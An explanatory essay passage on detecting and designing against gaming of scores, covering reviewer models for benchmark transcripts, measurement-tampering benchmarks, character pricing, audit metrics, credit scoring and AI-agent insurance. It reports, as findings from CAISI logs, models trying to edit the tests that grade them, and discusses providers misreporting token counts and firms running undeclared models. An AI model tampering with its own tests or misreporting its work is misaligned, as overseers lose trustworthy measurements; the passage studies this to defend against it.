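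To estimate how much gaming the reviewer models miss, someone has to read transcripts they did not flag. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a guide by staff of AISI, CAISI, METR and other bodies, recommends sampling both flagged and unflagged transcripts, with human raters who don't know what the model decided. The estimate will be rough. If a model flags 50 of 1,000 transcripts and people read 25 of the remaining 950, each miss they find adds 38 to the estimate.

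In *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) compared reviewer models with human graders in this way. They were looking for flaws in the tests, including some that let a model pass without the intended skill. The table shows GPT-5.4's results as a reviewer.

| Flaw | Flawed transcripts it caught | Sound transcripts it flagged |
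|---|---|---|
| The model could reach the answer | 70% | 16% |
| Guessing could succeed | 93% | 14% |
| Tools or software failed | 74% | 11% |
| Answer format was unclear | 25% | 3% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught fewer than half of the flawed transcripts in every row of the table, from 17% for failed tools or software to 45% for unclear answer formats. Context caused many of the false alarms. On a benchmark of hacking tasks, the reviewers flagged nearly every transcript for access to the answer, probably because searching for hidden information is part of those tasks. The true error rates may be higher than the table shows, because the human graders could see the models' verdicts and may have been influenced by them.

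Even a mediocre reviewer can help rule out a widespread problem. If 5% of transcripts are flawed and a reviewer catches half of those, each transcript has a 2.5% chance of being correctly flagged. The chance that none of 120 transcripts is correctly flagged is then 0.975¹²⁰, or about 5%. Mohl and colleagues therefore ask for about 120 clean transcripts if a model is the reviewer, or 75 if people are, because they assume people catch 80% of flaws.

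*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduced four artificial datasets for studying this kind of cheating before researchers had many real examples. In each dataset, several measurements can all report success even though the task has failed. In one, short programs guard or rob a vault, and three checks look for a diamond in it. Some code replaces the diamond with an equally hard rock, and other code makes the vault report a diamond that is no longer there. A detector trains on simple cases without tampering and on harder, unlabelled cases, then has to distinguish real successes from faked ones. The best techniques beat simple baselines on most of the datasets but left plenty of room for improvement.

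By late 2025, CAISI had found real cases in its logs of ordinary programming tests, where several models had tried to edit the tests that would grade them. The attempts failed because the grading software restores the original tests before grading. Transcript review can catch tampering only if it is visible in the record, whereas Roger and colleagues had hoped to catch it by using what the model itself knows.

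### When half of those flagged are innocent

All of these tests make mistakes, which matter more when gaming is rare. If 50 of 1,000 parties game, a test that catches 90% of them but also flags 5% of honest parties will flag 45 parties that game and about 48 that don't.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 50 parties that game | 45 | 5 |
| 950 honest parties | 47.5 | 902.5 |

Only 45 of the 92.5 flagged parties are guilty, or about 49%. In general,

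share guilty = (base rate × catch rate) / (base rate × catch rate + (1 − base rate) × false-alarm rate)

The base rate is the share of all parties that game. With the same test, 82% of flagged parties would be guilty if the base rate were 20%, but only 15% would be if it were 1%.

The result is worse for GPT-5.4 on reachable answers. If 5% of transcripts had that flaw, only 19% of its flags would be right, so CAISI has good reason to have people check what its reviewer models flag. For Chicago, Jacob and Levitt simulated an outstanding teacher who raised the scores of half her class by six questions, and their method wrongly flagged her as a cheat 2% of the time. It caught a crude cheat with the same gains just over half the time. If 5% of teachers with gains this large cheated, about 57% of those flagged would be guilty. Ordinary honest teachers produce smaller gains and so should trigger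 fewer false alarms, but no school should dismiss anyone on odds like these.

Fining everyone the first test flagged would punish 45 guilty parties and 47 or 48 honest ones. With a stricter cut-off that caught 60% of gamers and flagged 0.5% of honest parties, 86% of those flagged would be guilty, but 20 gamers would escape instead of five. A second check on the flagged parties works better. If it is as accurate as the first and its errors are independent, it leaves about 40 guilty parties and two or three honest ones, so about 94% are guilty. Chicago's retest was close to such an independent check, because it used new answers that teachers had no chance to alter.

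A 49% hit rate is excellent for deciding whom to audit. Auditing the 92 or 93 flagged parties would find 45 that game, compared with four or five from the same number of random audits. A ranking such as Chang and colleagues' also works, because an auditor can start at the top and stop when the money runs out, without treating a high rank as proof of gaming. If the audits deter people and gaming falls from 5% to 1%, the test will still flag 58 or 59 parties in every 1,000, but only nine of them will be gaming.

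## Scoring rules that make gaming pointless

Every method of detecting gaming flags some honest parties and misses some dishonest ones. The alternative is to redesign the score so that manipulation does not change it, or changes it too little to be worth the effort.

### Charging by the character

A provider that charges by the token can bill "Tangier, Morocco" as four tokens or as seven. The text has 16 characters, including the comma and space, however the provider splits it, and the customer can count them. If the provider charges by the character instead, it does not earn more by reporting a false split.

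Artola Velasco and colleagues prove that if a bill is the sum of prices for individual tokens, only prices based on characters remove the gain from misreporting how a text was split. For that gain to disappear, every split of the text must cost the same. One possible split is into single characters, so the text must cost the sum of its characters' prices. A provider could charge more for some characters than for others, but a uniform price per character is the simplest choice.

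Such prices are also easier to compare. Under token pricing, a dishonest provider can advertise a price 20% below a rival's and make up the difference by reporting 25% more tokens.

The provider's costs still depend on tokens, so its profit margin varies from one answer to the next. To keep the average margin about the same, Artola Velasco and colleagues suggest multiplying the token price by the average number of tokens per character in past answers. At $10 per million tokens and four characters per token, the price would be $2.50 per million characters. If running costs are $6 per million tokens, the margin on a typical answer stays at 40%. But when an answer averages two characters per token, the provider takes in $5 per million tokens and loses money.

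In tests with a small Llama model, between 92.4% and 94.1% of answers remained profitable, depending on the original margin. The unprofitable answers had fewer characters per token than average, as answers to non-English prompts often do. A provider might respond by charging more for some languages. It would also have a reason to develop a tokenizer that splits text in those languages into fewer tokens, which would save computing power.

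### One score for every version of a post

Charging by the character is an example of *manipulation invariance*, the property that changing only how something is presented does not change its score. *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) applies this idea to safety audits of recommender systems, the software that chooses what people see on a social network. Regulators in Britain and the European Union increasingly treat numerical metrics as evidence that a platform complies with online-safety law. But an automatic detector may give the same harmful video a much lower harm score if the platform changes its caption or thumbnail.

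In this model, the audit metric is the average detector score of everything the platform recommends, and the platform passes if the average is at most 0.20. The auditor groups versions with the same meaning into classes. The metric is manipulation invariant if it depends only on how often the platform recommends each class, not on which versions it picks within a class. A metric that scores each version separately is not manipulation invariant if any two versions in a class have different scores.

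Giving every version the highest score in its class repairs the scoring rule. Burnat and Davidson's example has three harmful posts, each with an equally harmful reworded version.

| Harmful post | Original version | Reworded version | Repaired score for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.95 |
| Second | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.85 |
| Third | 0.90 | 0.12 | 0.90 |

If a share H of all recommendations is harmful, the repaired metric is at least 0.85 × H. A platform that passes the audit must therefore have

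H ≤ 0.20 / 0.85 = 0.235

so at most 23.5% of its recommendations are harmful. Under the original scores, a harmful recommendation may add as little as 0.10 to the metric. The bound is then 0.20/0.10 = 2.0, or 200% of recommendations, which rules out nothing.

In this example, a platform that cares only about engagement can pass the original audit with a score of 0.15 while recommending only harmful posts. Under the repaired metric, its best choice is 7.4% harmful posts. That is well below the bound because the harmless posts also have positive scores and use up some of the 0.20. In 500 randomly generated catalogues, the repair lowered the average harmful share from 100% to 11.6%. The bound is proven, but these results come from artificial data and don't show how much any real platform would change.

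Giving each version the average score of its class would also be manipulation invariant, but the bound would be looser, at 0.421. A platform could also lower a class's average, but not its maximum, by adding many low-scoring versions. Burnat and Davidson prove that the highest-score rule raises scores the least among rules that give every version in a class the same score and never lower a version's score.

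The auditor decides which versions are equivalent, under a published protocol. The protocol lists the kinds of change it covers, such as new spellings or captions, and what must stay the same, such as the group that a hateful post attacks. It also sets how confident reviewers must be that two versions mean the same thing. An auditor who is too lenient can put two quite different posts in one class through a chain of plausible matches, but the repair stops working if the auditor is too strict. In one test, raising the required confidence from 0.70 to 0.90 separated a harmful post from its reworded version. The reworded version then kept its own score of 0.10, and the bound went back to 2.0.

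The bound of 0.235 also assumes that all versions in a class are equally harmful and that the auditor has labelled every class correctly. If each label could be wrong with a probability of up to 18%, the auditor must add 0.18 to the bound. This limit must hold for each label, not just on average, because a platform can concentrate its recommendations on the few versions the auditor mislabelled. The detector must also recognise at least one version of every harmful post. If every version of some post scores 0.05 or less, the bound is 4.0 or worse.

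### Giving less weight to data that people can fake

A borrower's inflated income has no equivalent versions from which a lender could take the highest, but the lender can rely less on figures that borrowers can inflate. Frankel and Kartik's *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (2019) explains why the lender should rely on them even less than its own data suggest.

A simplified example shows the reason. A lender wants to estimate borrowers' reliability, which has a variance of 1, from a figure they report. The figure equals reliability plus inflation, and inflation equals the weight *w* that the lender gives the figure times the borrower's skill at gaming. That skill also has a variance of 1 and is unrelated to reliability. The lender can subtract the average inflation but not the differences between borrowers, so its average squared error is

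(1 − w)² + w⁴

The first term is the loss from underusing the information in the figure, and the second is the loss from unequal gaming.

| How the lender chooses the weight | Weight | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the figure | 0 | 1.00 |
| Relies on data from before anyone gamed | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Re-estimates until the weight stops changing | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Commits in advance to the best weight | 0.59 | 0.29 |

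A lender who re-estimates the weight treats the inflation in the latest data as given, while one who commits to a weight in advance also takes into account that a lower weight will reduce inflation. The commitment is hard to keep because, once borrowers have responded to a weight of 0.59, a weight of 0.74 would predict better on the lender's data. If the lender switches, borrowers will inflate more the next time.

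Frankel and Kartik's slides, *Improving Information*, give search engines, online shops and governments as examples of users that may be able to commit. But competition pushes lenders and colleges towards whatever weight currently predicts best, and lowering that weight might take government policy or collusion.

Gamba and Hennessy's lender could sometimes gain by exaggerating the weight instead, until every borrower inflated by the same fixed amount. Lowering the weight and exaggerating it both reduce the differences in gaming between borrowers. Lowering it works better when borrowers can vary how much they inflate, as they probably can with most financial figures.

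### A field experiment in Kenya

To set such weights in practice, a user needs to know how easily people can fake each kind of data. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight measured this directly in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2025). In the simplest version of their model, a person changes a behaviour by w/c, where w is its weight in the score and c is how hard it is to fake. Their method chooses the weights that predict best after people make these changes.

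The setting was Kenya, where lenders use phone apps that turn a person's phone use into a credit score. About 27% of adults there had an outstanding loan of this kind at the time, according to an estimate quoted in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), an earlier version of the paper. The researchers worked with the Busara Center for Behavioral Economics in Nairobi to build a similar app and gave it to 1,557 people. They registered the design in advance. In outline, they did three things:

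1. They recorded how people used their phones and trained models to predict traits such as income and intelligence.
2. They offered randomly assigned rewards for particular behaviours, such as making more calls in a week, and measured how much people changed them.
3. They offered people up to 1,000 shillings if the app classified them as, for example, a high earner. Some people faced a standard scoring rule and others a manipulation-aware one, and the researchers varied how much people knew about the rule.

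People found it easier to change their outgoing calls and texts than their incoming ones, and easier to change texts than calls. They also found it easier to change the average length of their calls than the variation in length. The standard rule used LASSO, a common statistical method that shrinks the weights of all predictors and drops the weaker ones. LASSO does not account for how easily people can fake a behaviour, so it may keep the one they fake most.

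The manipulation-aware rules classified people more accurately on average. Telling people how the rule worked reduced the performance of the standard rules by 23%, but that of the manipulation-aware rules by only 9.3%. Björkegren and colleagues therefore estimate that their method reduced the performance loss from disclosure by 59%. The standard error is 18.7 percentage points, so the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about a fifth to nearly all of the loss.

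This is stronger evidence than a simulation, because real people were trying to beat the rule for money. The average weekly payout was about the size of a typical app loan. But the measured difficulty of faking each behaviour may change. A program that makes calls automatically, for example, would make outgoing calls much easier to fake, and the lender would have to measure the difficulty again. People who described themselves as tech-savvy also found it easier to change their behaviour, and a single set of weights for everyone cannot remove that advantage. The paper's change of title from "Manipulation-Proof" to "Manipulation-Robust" fits these results.

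### An insurance contract for AI agents

The Kenyan researchers faced one kind of manipulation, but a contract with many terms can be manipulated in several ways. In *Gaming-Resistant Insurance Contracts for Autonomous AI Agents*, Chen (2026) designs insurance for companies whose AI agents issue refunds, send emails or take other consequential actions. The insurer charges a toll for each action, based on its risk compared with a safe fallback. Chen lists five ways a company could lower its tolls. Clauses from an earlier paper by Chen block two of them, and the other three need new clauses.

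| What the company could do | Clause that blocks it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Split an action into smaller ones within one account | The toll depends on the account's running total | existing |
| Choose the safe fallback after seeing the toll | The contract fixes the fallback in advance | existing |
| Spread actions over several accounts or sessions | The insurer adds up everything under common control | new |
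| Use a model whose garbled commands fail before the insurer prices them | The company pays a fee, and the insurer assumes the costliest reading of an ambiguous command | new |
| Declare a reliable model and run a worse one | The company pays a penalty if the insurer detects a mismatch | new |

In Chen's example, an agent pays out $1,000 in refunds, and the toll is half of whatever each account refunds above $100. Refunding the whole sum from one account would cost $450 in tolls, but refunding $100 from each of ten accounts would cost nothing. Under the new clause, the toll is half of the combined total, or $500, however the company divides the refunds.

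The penalty for declaring the wrong model can be calculated like the penalty in a random audit. If the correct charge for the worse model on these refunds is $700, a false declaration saves $200. An insurer that detects 30% of false declarations needs a penalty of at least $200/0.3, or about $667. If the insurer can never detect a profitable false declaration, no finite penalty will deter it.

Chen proves that honest conduct pays at least as well as any of the five manipulations, given these clauses and some further assumptions. Only the manipulation that uses garbled commands has been checked against data from real models, and that check was a calculation, not a trial of the contract. The language model Kimi-K2.5 produced garbled commands in all six runs of a pilot and at a rate of about 36% in a larger test. If the insurer treated a garbled command as a safe outcome, the company would avoid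 a toll averaging about $7,131. Suppose a successful action is worth $1,350 to the company and a failed one costs it $500. The company then loses $5,781 per action with a reliable model, but only $500 with one that always fails. A fee of about $5,280 for each failure would remove the difference.

These numbers probably overstate the temptation, because the average toll in the calculation is about five times the average loss from a destructive action. At that price, the company would do better not to run the agent at all. If tolls were closer to actual losses, an agent that never completes a task would rarely be worth having.

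### Sealed tests and measured progress

A *sealed test set* protects a score by hiding the questions from the party being tested. Secure hardware can hide them even from the company that runs the model. But a developer may still be able to learn from the scores alone. If it submits thousands of slightly different models and always keeps the higher-scoring one, its model will gradually fit the quirks of those questions.

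Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant*, calculate how far such a score can exceed real improvement. They measure a model's *loss*, which is lower when the model predicts the right answers with more confidence. Its progress in each round of training is the old loss minus the new loss on the same sealed test. If the loss goes from 2.0 to 1.5, then 1.8, then 1.5 again, total progress is 0.5 − 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.5, the first loss minus the last. If the tester counted only the gains, the total would be 0.8, and the model could add another 0.3 each time it forgot and relearned the same material.

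A test with a limited number of questions measures the true loss imperfectly. Let Δ be the largest error it makes on any model that the developer could produce. Then

measured progress ≤ real improvement + 2Δ

because the test can overstate the first loss by at most Δ and understate the last by at most Δ. The rounds in between cancel out, so the bound stays the same however many there are.

If the loss lies between 0 and 1 and there are N possible models, chosen without knowledge of the n test questions, then with 95% probability

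Δ ≤ √(ln(40N) / 2n)

With 1,000 possible models and 10,000 questions, measured progress can exceed real improvement by at most 0.046. With 100 questions, the limit is 0.46, which is too loose for most purposes.

A large neural network can represent so many possible models that the bound may be useless. The network can memorise the test if it has access to the questions. When Mittal and Gupta trained a model directly on a test of 24 items, its measured loss improved by 2.39 while its true loss got worse by 1.50.

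They also simulated an attacker who saw only scores and could make 8,000 queries against a test of 200 items. The scores overstated progress by 3.24, about twice the researchers' calculated limit of 1.64. Drawing a fresh subset of the questions for each query reduced the overstatement to 1.37. It fell to zero when the researchers rounded the scores, released only one score, or used a "ladder", which reports a new score only when it clearly beats the previous best. A larger test also helped, as the attacker exceeded the limit in all 20 trials with tests of up to 800 items but in none with 3,200 or more.

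These release rules work by limiting what the developer learns, so an honest developer also has more trouble telling which changes improved its model. A sealed test, like Chicago's retest, doesn't stop teachers from drilling question formats.

### The cost to honest parties

Scores that resist gaming can be harsher on people who never gamed the old ones. For example, a platform might recommend only harmless posts, each with a detector score of 0.05. A quarter of these posts might also have another version that the platform never shows and that the detector mistakenly scores at 0.70. The original metric is then 0.05, but the repaired metric is 0.25 × 0.70 + 0.75 × 0.05 = 0.21, so the platform fails the audit. Burnat and Davidson's tests could not show this problem because none of their harmless posts had a high-scoring version.

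Chen's new clause has a similar effect on small companies. A company that makes a single honest refund of $100 used to pay no toll and now pays $50. It seems the insurer could avoid this by exempting the first $100 of the combined total. It would then charge $450 on refunds totaling $1,000, however the company divided them, and nothing on a single refund of $100.

Lower weights also waste information if people game less than the user expected. In the lending example, if nobody inflates anything, a weight of 1 predicts perfectly, while a weight of 0.59 gives an average squared error of 0.17. The borrowers who lose the most are those whose reliability shows mainly in behaviour that others could fake, because the lender discounts their best evidence. It is therefore much better to measure how hard gaming is, as Björkegren and colleagues did, than to guess.

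These designs protect only against the manipulations that their designers foresaw. Burnat and Davidson's guarantee does not cover new versions outside the published kinds of change, or a platform that lobbies the auditor over which versions count as equivalent. Chen describes a sixth route: the company can influence the tolls by choosing the actions that the insurer uses to calibrate them. No clause in the contract blocks this, although Chen suggests that the insurer could calibrate on its own separate sample. Neither charging by the character nor signing the token count stops a provider from letting its model produce needlessly long answers.
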